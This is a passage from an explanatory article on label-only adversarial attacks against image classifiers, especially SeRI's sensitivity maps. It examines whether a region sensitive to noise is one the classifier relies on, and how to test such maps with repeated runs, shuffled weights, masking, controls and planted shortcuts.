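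Another theorem concerns the starting direction, which is noise with the same strength at each frequency as the photograph. If an entry of this noise has correlation ρ with a stand-in for the gradient, its expected sign agreement is (2/π)arcsin(ρ), on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.064, so the signs match 53 per cent of the time. The revised paper adds an error term for the difference between the stand-in and the real gradient, and guarantees a positive average only if the agreement exceeds that error.

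The correlation between the noise and the gradient is an assumption, and the way the noise is generated cannot produce it for a fixed image and classifier. Each frequency component is as likely to be positive as negative, so every noise direction is as likely as its opposite and the average cosine with the gradient is zero. Matching the photograph's frequencies can still increase the cosine's magnitude, and labels can then help the attacker choose a useful direction.

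The measurements are more encouraging than the theorem. On a ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues found that the shaped noise had a higher cosine similarity with the gradient's signs than the other starting directions they compared. It changed the label at an average l-infinity size of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction. They also report that their search, which keeps stretches of equal sign together, reached higher cosine similarities than searches with equal-sized blocks.

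The photograph's frequencies predict sensitivity better for some models than for others. For brightness, the correlation was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, but only 0.03 for the ordinary ResNet-50. For the two colour components, it was above 0.9 for the ResNet-50 and negative for the WideResNet-50. An attacker could instead target the frequencies to which a particular model is most sensitive, but Liu and colleagues found that this gained little on that model and did much worse on others.

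### Labels that change from query to query

All these estimates depend on the classifier returning the same label each time it is queried with the same image, a requirement that *SeRI* inherits from ADBA. Randomised defences add noise to the input, so the label can change between identical queries.

Suppose each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In a round where the unchanged perturbation is best, neither altered copy should change the label at the stored radius, but there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one appears to. SeRI can then replace the better perturbation with a worse one. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this chance falls to about 2 per cent per round, or about ten false changes in 500 such rounds.

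A false success can also affect later rounds. If it lowers the stored radius below the true boundary distance, the search may reject real improvements because they fail the test at that radius. It can also accept further errors, while the map continues to gain apparent detail.

Repeating each query and taking the majority label helps if the errors are independent. Five repetitions reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but 2,000 queries then allow only 100 rounds and 301 regions.

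Noise added to the input is harder to average out, because the label is least stable near the boundary, where SeRI makes its comparisons. Suppose two candidates have boundary distances of 3.38 and 3.48, and the noise shifts the crossing point randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a radius halfway between, the first candidate changes the label 54 per cent of the time and the second 46 per cent. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 600 queries, instead of the usual four.

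Averaging random probes is less sensitive to wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the useful part of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the random error stays about the same. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the expected cosine from 10,000 probes falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Randomised labels can even provide information that fixed labels don't, because the share of repeated queries that return a different class changes gradually as the image approaches the boundary. An attacker with enough queries to repeat them can use that share as a rough score.

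## Whether a sensitive region is one the classifier relies on

Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the sensitivity map is brightest on the bird's head. It is natural to conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its head. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. Noise on the head brings the decision boundary nearer.
2. The label therefore depends on the pixels there.
3. The classifier therefore uses the head as evidence for "bird".

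The abstract of *SeRI* describes sensitive regions as ones that "strongly influence the model's prediction", which is the second step but not the last. The last step is to claim that the classifier relies on a region, meaning that it uses the region's content as evidence for the label it gives. A region can influence the label without the classifier relying on it, because noise can also change the label by creating evidence for another class in a region that contained none.

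### What the search shows directly

SeRI itself comes close to testing the first step, since it strengthens the noise in a region only when its label comparisons favour it. A user can check a finished map by deleting the noise in a region that scores high and measuring the boundary distance with and without it. Each measurement takes about ten queries. The distance rises if the noise was helping as much as its strength suggests. The result applies only to the base attack's noise pattern, and a sensitive region can still score low if its noise has the wrong signs.

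The second step is true in the limited sense that two images near the boundary can differ only in the hot region and have different labels. But both images also contain noise outside that region, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the hot region alone would change the label of the original photograph. To test this, the user can delete all the noise outside the region and strengthen the rest until the label changes or the pixels reach their limits. If the label changes, the original photograph's label depends on that region, but if it doesn't, a different pattern of noise in the same region might still change it.

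### Two detectors

Even a region that passes both checks may be much brighter or darker than its role in the classification suggests. For example, a classifier might have two detectors that look at separate pixels, one for a head and one for a wing. Suppressing the head detector might require noise with an l2 norm of 3 on the head pixels, and suppressing the wing detector a norm of 1 on the wing pixels.

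If the classifier needs both its wing detector and its head detector to return "bird", an attacker only has to suppress one of them. The smallest attack puts all its noise on the wing and changes the label at a distance of 1. The map therefore shows low sensitivity at the head, although the classifier cannot return "bird" without it.

If either detector is enough for "bird", the attacker has to suppress both. The shortest distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and the head receives 9/10 of the squared noise. The head is hot because its detector is harder to suppress, even though the classifier could recognise the bird from the wing alone. No amount of noise on the head alone would change the label, so here the second step fails for the original photograph.

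SeRI would start moving towards these opposite maps in its first useful comparison. Suppose the base perturbation puts equally strong, well-aimed noise on the head and the wing, and SeRI tests the head.

| What "bird" requires | Distance if head noise is weakened | Distance if unchanged | Distance if strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 1.02 | 1.41 | 2.06 |
| Either detector | 15.30 | 4.24 | 3.43 |

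SeRI weakens the noise on the head if both detectors are needed and strengthens it if either is enough. The detectors, the photograph and the base perturbation are the same in both cases.

A classifier might also add up evidence instead of applying a strict rule. Suppose both detectors contribute the same score when there is no noise. The head detector's score falls steadily to zero as its noise grows to 3, and the other's as its noise grows to 1. If the label changes once the total has fallen by 40 per cent, the best attack puts 10 per cent of the squared noise on the head. The detectors again contribute equally, so the difference in brightness reflects only how quickly noise reduces each score.

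The brightest region marks the weakest detector if the classifier needs all of its detectors, but the most robust one if any single detector is enough. A map built from labels alone does not show which rule the classifier follows, so a bright region over the head has at least two opposite explanations.

### Noise that favours another class

Noise can move an image to the decision boundary by lowering the score of the original class or by raising a rival's. Suppose each unit of noise on the bird's head lowers the "bird" score by 1, and each unit on the empty sky raises the "aeroplane" score by 4. If the boundary is flat, the attack that reaches it with the least noise puts 16/17 (94 per cent) of its squared noise on the sky. Yet replacing the sky with plain grey would not change the "bird" score.

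A hot region can contain evidence against the label. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) describes a photograph of a sundae to which a small vision transformer gave a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The paper's method, SEAMS, uses gradients to find a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output. It selected the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce". An attacker who wants to change the label from "ice cream" to "chocolate sauce" could weaken the scoop or strengthen the drizzle. If the attack strengthened the drizzle, that region would be hot because it supports the rival class.

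The cell-by-cell removal test in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* measures how much the noise in each cell suppresses the true class and how much it promotes the target class. The researchers call the noise in a cell suppression-dominated if its effect on the true class is more than twice its effect on the target, promotion-dominated if the reverse holds, and balanced otherwise. In the badger image that a network labels "computer", most of the noise promoted "computer".

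The same study compares these effects with class activation maps, heatmaps that show which parts of an image support a given class inside the network. Suppressing noise tended to lie where the original image supported the true class, and promoting noise where the adversarial image supported the target. Where the two areas overlapped, the noise often both suppressed the true class and promoted the target. This supports the idea that part of the heat on an object comes from suppressing evidence the classifier was using. The match for promoting noise is partly expected, though, because that activation map comes from an image that already contains the noise.

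A moderate overlap also means little. The study measures overlap as the fraction of the perturbation's l2 norm that falls inside the highest-valued 30 per cent of the activation map. Evenly spread noise would score √0.3, or about 0.55, even though it has no relation to the map.

*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin et al., 2025) also reports two categories of adversarial noise, "obscuring" and "leading". The names suggest a similar division between noise that hides the original class and noise that points to another.

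The division between suppression-dominated and promotion-dominated noise is partly a matter of convention, because adding the same amount to every class's score changes neither the label nor the probabilities. Suppose that the noise in a cell lowers "badger" by 3 and raises "computer" by 1, which makes it suppression-dominated. In a second network, the same noise might also add 2 to every score, so that "badger" falls by 1 and "computer" rises by 3. The noise is now promotion-dominated, although the two networks return identical probabilities. A user cannot tell from labels which description is right, but can use them to test whether the content already in the region matters, by removing that content instead of adding noise to it.

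### What a hot background shows

In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explicitly infer reliance from sensitivity, arguing that vulnerable backgrounds suggest that a model may rely too much on irrelevant details. Their attack uses scores to search for single pixels that each change the label when recoloured. It penalises candidates that lie close together, so it finds vulnerable pixels across the image.

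On CIFAR-10, the attack found such pixels in 28 to 60 per cent of the images, depending on the network, with an average of about 40 per affected image. In 61 to 67 per cent of the affected images, at least one of these pixels was in the background. Zhao and colleagues connect this with recurring scenery in the training data. In a sample of training images, 81 per cent of the plane images included sky and 90 per cent of the ship images included sea.

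However, an image has about 40 vulnerable pixels, so finding at least one in the background is a weak test. The share of all vulnerable pixels that lay in the background is more useful, and it was 29 to 40 per cent. If the background typically covers half the image, vulnerable pixels are less common there than on the object. Vulnerable background pixels also lowered confidence in the true class by less, 47 to 58 percentage points on average compared with 55 to 74 for those on the object.

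These pixels may also be sensitive without the classifier relying on them. A brightly coloured dot in the sky is new content, and a network can react to the dot without having used the sky to recognise the plane. Replacing the sky and checking whether the label is still "plane" would directly test whether the network used the sky.

The targeted attacks provide better evidence that the networks use scenery. Changing a background pixel often turned "ship" into "plane", but the reverse was less common. Zhao and colleagues note that 60 of 100 ship images contained sky, whereas only 7 of 100 plane images contained sea. This is consistent with the networks treating sky as evidence for "plane". If so, the sky in those ship images is sensitive because it supports the attacker's target class, and the evidence for "ship" may be elsewhere.

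### Patterns that people cannot see

A highly sensitive patch of grass may not be an error, even if a person sees nothing in it that identifies the object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those classes. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat".

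A new network trained only on these images reached 63 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The alterations must have contained patterns that help predict the classes of real photographs. In a second version, all images from the same original class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong class, but accuracy was still 44 per cent.

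Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class in ordinary images but a small change can reverse them. A classifier that uses these features in the grass relies on the grass, even if a person can't see them. This is the best general argument for the third step, since it links the noise that changes a label to patterns that classifiers use. However, it directly supports that step only for the new label. A perturbation that adds "cat" patterns to an image of a dog shows what the network uses to recognise cats, but not necessarily what it used to recognise that dog.

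Some adversarial noise contains no predictive features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but were designed not to fool others. Networks trained on the relabelled perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features from ordinary supervised training lose most of their usefulness under other training methods, such as reconstructing hidden parts of images. A perturbation that also fools independently trained classifiers is therefore more likely to contain predictive features. A user can test whether a perturbation fools other models without querying the target.

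### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that small perturbations can reverse, so the network's sensitivity should more closely match what people see. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible parts of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise to people. High sensitivity on a visible feature is therefore better evidence that the model relies on that feature when the model has been adversarially trained.

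Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Adversarial training of a ResNet18 reduced the share of images with vulnerable pixels from 28 per cent to 14 or 10 per cent, depending on the training method. But the share of vulnerable pixels in the background rose from 29 per cent to 49 or 54 per cent. If sensitivity always indicated reliance, the trained networks would rely more on the background.

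Another possible explanation, as in the two-detector example, is that training made the evidence on the object harder to suppress, so the background became the easiest place to attack even if the network used it no more than before. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that training reduced sensitivity more on objects than elsewhere. The images that remained vulnerable may also have been unusual. Measuring how often each network keeps its label when the background is replaced would separate these possibilities.

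The heatmaps in *SeRI* concentrate on the main object as the search proceeds, but this is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the object than it appears. A classifier that relies on the object should often produce such maps, but so should one whose label is easiest to change by turning the object into something similar. Zhao and colleagues found that changes from "cat" to "dog", and from "dog" to "cat", came mostly from pixels on the animal. Photographers also tend to place objects near the centre, so heatmap values on the object have to be compared with those at the centre of the image in general.

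### Finding a sufficient region from labels

Masking tests the image's own content. A sufficient region is a set of pixels that keeps the original label when everything else is masked. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, find small regions of this kind with a tool called ReX, which needs only the top label, as SeRI does. They define an explanation as a sufficient region with no smaller sufficient region inside it. Finding one exactly is computationally intractable, so ReX approximates it in these steps:

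1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask different combinations of the rectangles and record which of the resulting images keep the label.
3. Give each rectangle a score based on how few others have to be masked before masking it changes the label.
4. Divide the important rectangles into four again and repeat, normally until they contain fewer than ten pixels.
5. Start again from other random divisions, and average the scores to rank the pixels.
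6. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

SeRI and ReX both divide regions into four, but SeRI changes the noise in one region at a time, while ReX masks combinations of regions. If the classifier needs both of two rectangles, ReX keeps one visible while it subdivides the other. ReX's random divisions also reduce the effect of where the first lines fall. If a small object is in the middle of the image, the classifier might need all four quadrants to recognize it. The quadrants would then get equal scores, which reveal little, but another division may isolate the object.

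In simple cases, ReX can use about as many queries as SeRI. Four rectangles can be masked in 14 combinations, excluding the fully visible and fully masked images. If only one rectangle matters at each level, reducing a 224-by-224 image to pieces of fewer than ten pixels takes seven levels and about 100 queries. Twenty random starts then take about 2,000 queries, and revealing 3 to 5 per cent of the pixels one at a time adds 1,500 to 2,500 more. ReX needs more queries if it has to follow several combinations.

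In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, the sufficient regions averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the image. In one image of a ladybird, the region was less than 1 per cent. A photograph of a bus with a person in front of it had two separate sufficient regions, one of them around the rear tyre. The front tyre was sufficient only together with a small piece of the rear one. Thus a sufficient region is one way for the classifier to reach its label, and other regions may work equally well.

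This is the information that a sensitivity map lacks in the two-detector example:

| Test | "Bird" needs both detectors | Either detector is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared noise on the head in the smallest attack | 0% | 90% |
| Label when the head is masked | Not "bird" | "Bird" |
| Label when only the head is visible | Not "bird" | "Bird" |
| Smallest sufficient region | Head and wing together | Head alone or wing alone |

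*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), the forerunner of ReX, expresses the difference as a number. It counts a pixel as a cause of the label if some set of other pixels, possibly empty, can be masked without changing the label, but masking the pixel as well changes it. The pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest such set. If we treat each detector as one pixel, the head and the wing each have a responsibility of 1 when both are needed, because k is 0. When either is enough, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other has to be masked first, so k is 1.

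The 2026 paper also defines "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the pixel. This reverses the numbers, giving 1/2 when both detectors are needed and 1 when either is enough. Unlike the smallest attack, both definitions treat the head and the wing equally.

### Whether sufficient pixels are also sensitive

Trędowicz and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency in photographs with several instances of the same object. In a basket of strawberries, a sensitivity-based map marks all the visible strawberries, whereas SEAMS tends to select one or a few, because those are enough to preserve the model's output. An attacker trying to remove the label may have to alter every strawberry, just as both detectors had to be suppressed when either was enough.

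To test the distinction, they restricted a gradient-based attack to the 5 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest. They attacked two vision transformers, starting from 100 correctly classified ImageNet images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and the smallest limit at which they report success.

| Method that selected the pixels | Success at 8/255, ViT-B/16 | Success at 8/255, DeiT-III-B/16 | Smallest limit, ViT-B/16 | Smallest limit, DeiT-III-B/16 |
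|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Input × gradient | 97.5% | 61.2% | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% | 2/255 | 4/255 |

The sufficient pixels needed at least as large a perturbation as those from every other method, which is evidence that the two properties differ. But several results are ties, and some gaps are small. The percentages correspond to 81 images for the first model and 85 for the second, so the difference between SEAMS and LeGrad on ViT-B/16 comes from four images.

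The attack also succeeded on most of the images when it could alter only the sufficient pixels, so small changes to content that is enough for a label can still remove that label. The comparison includes no randomly chosen pixels, so it does not show whether sufficient pixels are more or less sensitive than average. It also does not include a label-only map. All the sensitivity methods had access to the model's internals, and SeRI's hot regions might behave differently.

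Different networks can also use different sufficient pixels for the same label. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated SEAMS on one network from different random starts, the masks for the predicted class had an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.27 between a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Zhao and colleagues found even less agreement for vulnerable pixels, with an overlap of 5 to 8 per cent between pairs of networks. A model may therefore still rely on a hot region that appears only in its own map.

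### How the fill affects a masking test

The result of masking an image can depend on what replaces the missing pixels. With SEAMS masks for the predicted class, the probability for an image of a spaniel was 0.34 when the rest of the image was grey and 0.93 when the rest was a blurred copy of the original. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability rose from 0.26 to 1.00. The blurred surroundings evidently contributed, so the masks alone were not strictly sufficient.

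Filling the gaps by interpolation creates a different problem, because a high score can come from pixels that are well placed for reconstructing the image rather than pixels that contain the decisive evidence. On a small vision transformer, keeping the top 10 per cent of pixels from SEAMS and interpolating the rest gave an average probability of 59 per cent for the correct class. Keeping a random 10 per cent, scattered evenly, gave 52 per cent, because the interpolation could reconstruct much of the picture. Pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients gave 28 per cent.

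A plain fill can also favour a particular class. If the classifier returns "bird" for a fully masked image, the smallest sufficient region for "bird" is empty under the definition of Chockler and colleagues. A user should therefore submit the fully masked image first, which takes one query, and repeat the other tests with several fills.

### Claims that need masking as well as a map

A sensitivity map alone shows only how a particular pattern of noise affects the label. The additional check, which applies only the noise within the region, can also show that altering the region is enough to change the label. Neither result shows that the classifier used the region's original content.

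Testing whether the classifier relies on the content of a sensitive region takes as few as two queries for each fill. The user masks the region in one query and everything else in the other.

| Label with the region masked | Label with only the region visible | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The region is necessary and sufficient, which is strong evidence of reliance |
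| Changes | Changes | The classifier needs the region in combination with others |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The region is one of at least two sufficient sources of evidence |
| Stays the same | Changes | No evidence of reliance; the heat may come from noise that favours another class |

The last result does not rule out reliance, because the region may contribute to a total that is high enough without it. Detecting such a contribution requires masking the region together with others, as ReX does. With three fills, the two basic tests use six queries per region, or 60 for the ten most sensitive regions on a map, compared with the 400 to 2,000 queries that SeRI uses for reweighting in its experiments.

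Regions with low sensitivity on the map need the same tests. If both detectors are necessary for the label, the smallest attack puts no noise on the head, but masking the head still changes the label. Similarly, showing that the classifier ignores the background requires replacing the background, even if the map gives it low sensitivity.

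## How to test a map without seeing inside the model

A map can look sensible to people, stay the same from run to run, or accurately describe the classifier, but none of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a blurred spot at the centre of every photograph looks sensible whenever the object is centred, and it is the same on every run, but it doesn't depend on the classifier and can be drawn without any queries. Two accurate maps of the same photograph can also differ if they are for different target classes.

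A map that looks sensible is only weak evidence about any one classifier. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that Square attack and One-pixel attack, both search-based, produced against different models. Recognisable features appeared once the average included enough perturbations. Averaging across models keeps what their perturbations have in common, so a recognisable pattern may reflect how classifiers in general respond to the photograph.

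Repeatability alone is also weak evidence. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs. They added slight noise to each image and measured how much the map's ranking of the pixels changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the two rankings are unrelated. Three gradient-based methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09. Constant maps that ignored the detector scored a perfect 0, which the researchers rightly do not count in the maps' favour.

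### Why a smaller perturbation is not enough

Attack papers mostly measure how well an attack performs, not how accurate its map is. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that evaluations typically rely on success rates and query counts alone. The main results for *SeRI* similarly compare perturbation sizes at equal query budgets. They show that the reweighting helped the attack, but an attack can improve a lot even when most of the weights are wrong.

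Suppose that the boundary is flat, that an image has 100 regions, and that the base noise has a strength of 1 in each. The best strengths, before rescaling, are 5 in ten sensitive regions and 1 in the other ninety. A poor map gets the ten sensitive regions right but sets the others by coin flips, 45 of them to 0 and 45 to 2. The boundary distance is proportional to the length of the noise divided by its product with the best strengths:

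| Map | Length / product | Change in boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| Even noise | 10/140 | – |
| Ten right values, ninety coin flips | √430/340 | 15% shorter |
| Best strengths | √340/340 | 24% shorter |

Ninety of the map's 100 values are wrong, yet using it still gives more than half of the possible reduction. So the user has to test the map itself to find out whether its values are right.

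### Repeating the map

The simplest test is to run the whole process several times on one photograph, with different random starts, and compare how the maps rank the regions. SeRI may divide the image differently in each run, so the user first averages each map over a fixed grid, such as 14 by 14 squares. Spearman's correlation then compares the rankings. For n squares without ties, it is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)),

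where D is the sum of the squared differences between each square's two ranks. If one map ranks five squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, and a value near 0 means unrelated orders.

Each run needs a new base perturbation. With the same base perturbation and a classifier whose labels are fixed, SeRI makes the same choices and produces the same map, so perfect agreement between runs would not be evidence that the map is reliable.

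Maps of different photographs should agree somewhat, because objects tend to be near the centre. If two runs on one photograph correlate at 0.6 and maps of different photographs correlate at 0.5, most of the agreement has little to do with the particular photograph. A report should therefore include both correlations.

The hottest squares may repeat even if the rest do not, since *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* found reliable guidance for only a small set of important pixels. It therefore helps to compare the hottest squares separately. Two unrelated maps with 196 squares would share about two of their 20 hottest, so an overlap of 12 would be far above chance even if the overall correlation were low.

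Changing the base attack shows whether the ranking depends on one attack's noise pattern. The target class should stay the same in every run. Two untargeted maps fairly test repeatability only if both attacks ended at the same label.

With a fixed number of queries, making more maps means less detail in each. For example, 10,000 queries are enough for one map with about 500 rounds of reweighting or five maps with about 100 rounds each. The five coarser maps are probably more useful to someone who wants to interpret the map, because a single map doesn't show which details would reappear in a second run.

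### Shuffling the weights

Repeated runs can produce the same map because they all make the same mistake. To test whether the map contains information about the classifier, the user can apply its weights to a new perturbation from a new start, rescale the result to the perturbation's original length, and measure the distance to the boundary. The user then repeats this with shuffled copies of the weights, which have the same values in different places. If the map shows where noise is effective, the real arrangement should give a shorter distance than the shuffled ones.

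The test needs a fresh perturbation because SeRI chose the weights to shorten the original perturbation's distance to the decision boundary. On the original, those weights would probably outperform shuffled ones even if they only corrected that perturbation's peculiarities. If the base attack spreads its noise unevenly, the weights partly compensate for the old noise pattern, so the user should transfer the strength of the reweighted noise in each region instead.

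Suppose the fresh perturbation has a boundary distance of 6.00 before reweighting. With the real weights, a binary search of about ten queries finds the crossing between 5.19 and 5.20. The user then submits each of 20 shuffled versions at a distance of 5.20, and all 20 keep the original label. The real map therefore gives a shorter boundary distance than every shuffle, unless the ray for one of the shuffled versions crossed the boundary earlier and crossed back.

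If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, each of the 21 versions would be equally likely to have the shortest distance. The probability that the real map would come first by luck is

p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

In general, p is (1 + k)/(1 + N), where N is the number of shuffles and k is the number that do at least as well as the real map. If two of the 20 shuffles had changed the label at 5.20, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14.

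The test takes about 30 queries, because the user already knows the distance to beat and each shuffle needs only one query. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.01 and the test takes about 110 queries, still far fewer than making the map takes.

SeRI's maps consist of blocks, and shuffling the weights pixel by pixel would break up the blocks rather than just move them. A fairer method is to cut the map into, say, 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels and shuffle those.

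The user also needs to measure the distance without any weights, because uneven weights in the wrong places lengthen it. On a flat boundary with even noise, giving a random half of the image a weight of 1.8 and the other half 0.2 typically lengthens the distance by about 28 per cent, from 6.00 to 7.7 in this example. A map that gave 6.5 would therefore beat most shuffled maps but still be worse than using no map.

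One success at p = 0.048 means little if the user tries many photographs. Among 100 uninformative maps, about five would beat all 20 shuffles. An informative map can also fail, because the fresh noise may have the wrong signs where the map shows high sensitivity. The test is more reliable if the user tries several fresh perturbations per photograph and counts successes over all the photographs tested.

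### Comparing with a centred blob and an edge map

A map can outperform its shuffled versions simply because the object is in the middle of the photograph and shuffling moves the weight away from it. To test this explanation, the user compares the map with a centred blob that has exactly the same weights, with the highest at the centre and the lowest at the corners. An edge map, with the highest weights where brightness changes most sharply, tests whether the real map merely traces outlines. Each control takes one more query at 5.20.

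Kuturin and colleagues show how much such controls can change a conclusion. They had full access to their detector, which detected AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. In their main comparison, they checked how well heatmaps located local AI edits in 200 real photographs. They also blurred each photograph in steps where its heatmap was hottest, and averaged the drop in the detector's raw score. The table shows their three controls and three of their fifteen methods.

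| Map | Peak falls inside the edit | Ranking of edited pixels (1 is perfect) | Share of heat inside the edit | Score drop from blurring, compared with the random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5% | 0.170 | 0.168 | – |
| Centred blob | 56.0% | 0.462 | 0.216 | +0.037 (unclear) |
| Edge map | 65.0% | 0.380 | 0.252 | +0.015 (unclear) |
| Occlusion | 60.5% | 0.256 | 0.287 | +0.176 |
| Region ensemble | 44.0% | 0.466 | 0.226 | +0.155 |
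| Pooling decomposition | 24.0% | 0.138 | 0.179 | +0.045 |

On the most familiar measure, whether the map's peak falls inside the edit, the edge map beat every real method that could be scored on all 200 photographs. A method called RISE reached 80 per cent, but on only five photographs. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the edge map's result to the dataset, where edits tend to be near the centre. Occlusion scored 60.5 per cent, which would have looked like a success without the controls.

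The controls did not win on every measure. The region ensemble, which combines three maps, matched the blob at ranking edited pixels, and occlusion put more of its heat inside the edits than any control did. The ensemble ranked pixels better than the blob for small edits (0.336 against 0.290) but worse for the largest (0.743 against 0.925), because a very large edit almost always covers the centre. The hardest comparison for a label-only map should therefore use photographs with small, off-centre objects.

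The blurring test gives different results. Twelve of the seventeen non-random maps clearly beat the random map on edited photographs, but the blob and edge maps did not. Pooling decomposition passed this test even though it ranked edited pixels worse than chance. Only the blurring test measures whether a map finds the places that affect the model, which can differ from the places people consider important.

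Even that test's results depend on the detector and on how the deleted areas are filled. On an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map clearly beat the random one. On that detector, filling the deleted areas with an average colour instead of a blur also reversed the sign of the region-based methods' estimated advantage, though none of those estimates was clearly different from zero. Occlusion works by blurring, so a blurring test may favour it. The shuffle test has a similar bias towards SeRI, because both use boundary distance. Passing the shuffle test is evidence that the map shows where noise is effective, but not that the classifier relies on those places. Testing for reliance requires masking.

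### Randomising the model's weights

Someone who controls a model can test a map by changing the model and checking whether the map changes too. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2018, replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. According to *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020), the test showed that some gradient-based maps hardly depend on the weights and behave like edge detectors. Hatakeyama and colleagues expect maps built from a model's inputs and outputs to be more faithful. That is plausible for SeRI's comparisons, but a map of the reweighted noise can also contain the base attack's pattern, including traces of a starting photograph.

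Keeping the photograph and the base perturbation the same for both networks isolates the effect of the labels. This can fail because a fully randomised network may return one label for almost every image, leaving no boundary to find. Kuturin and colleagues use a milder randomisation, retraining only the last part of the detector on shuffled labels. SeRI can run on such a network if the base perturbation still changes its label.

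A map that looks the same for a trained and a randomised network cannot be evidence of what the network learned in training. But a map that differs between the two may consist mostly of search errors, so the user has to compare the difference with the variation between repeats on the trained network. If repeats correlate at 0.3 and maps from the two networks at 0.25, the test provides almost no evidence that the map depends on training.

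A trained and a random network can also produce similar maps without any fault in the method. A white area cannot become brighter whatever the weights are, and in many convolutional networks pixels at the border enter fewer calculations than those in the middle. Even a map that depends strongly on the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Planting a shortcut

A user can test a map against a known right answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. The user trains a classifier on images where only a small coloured square predicts the class, then masks the square to check that the classifier uses it. A good map should show high sensitivity at the square. The square should appear in different places, mostly away from the centre, so that a map showing only a central blob doesn't pass the test.

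Noise might concentrate on a bright square for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as its sharp edges. A second classifier, trained on images where the square appears equally often in every class, controls for this. For the same photograph, the square should be hot in the first classifier's map and much cooler in the second's. This test also needs several base perturbations, because noise with the wrong signs can leave the square cold even when it determines the label.

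A map that passes this test may still miss some shortcuts. Kuturin and colleagues found an accidental one in their own detector, which at first scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images. Its real photographs were stored in one file format and its generated images in another. When the researchers converted the generated images to the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254, so most of the detector's apparent skill came from recognising the format. They point out that a map of such a detector could accurately show what it responds to, even though it responds to the wrong thing. Traces of compression are spread over the whole image, so no hot region can identify them.

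### Tests published for label-only attack maps

Some experiments described earlier come close to these tests. Shi and colleagues compared two patch maps, Brendel and colleagues compared perturbations from repeated runs, and Liu and colleagues compared search directions with the gradient.

Brunner and colleagues explain why the regional mask helps, but they say the explanation depends on their intuition about masking being correct. Running the same attack with a shuffled mask would test that intuition directly.

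According to the online summary of *SeRI*, its heatmaps agree with human perception. The summary, abstract and code instructions do not mention repeated maps, shuffled weights, trivial controls, randomised models or planted shortcuts. Published examples of the last four tests on any label-only attack map are hard to find. Researchers have the access they need to run these tests, since the code is public and the experiments use models they can run, retrain and randomise themselves.

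## What labels can reveal about a model's internals

A map that passes the tests in the previous section shows where noise can change the label. This section covers whether it also reveals anything about the model's internals, meaning its parameters, architecture, intermediate features and scores. Part of the answer is the same for every label-only method, however many queries the user makes.

### Models that give identical labels

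Suppose two models return the same label for every possible input. With the same random choices, SeRI produces the same map for both, because each query gets the same answer and so leads to the same next query. A label-only map therefore cannot be evidence for any property that differs between two such models.

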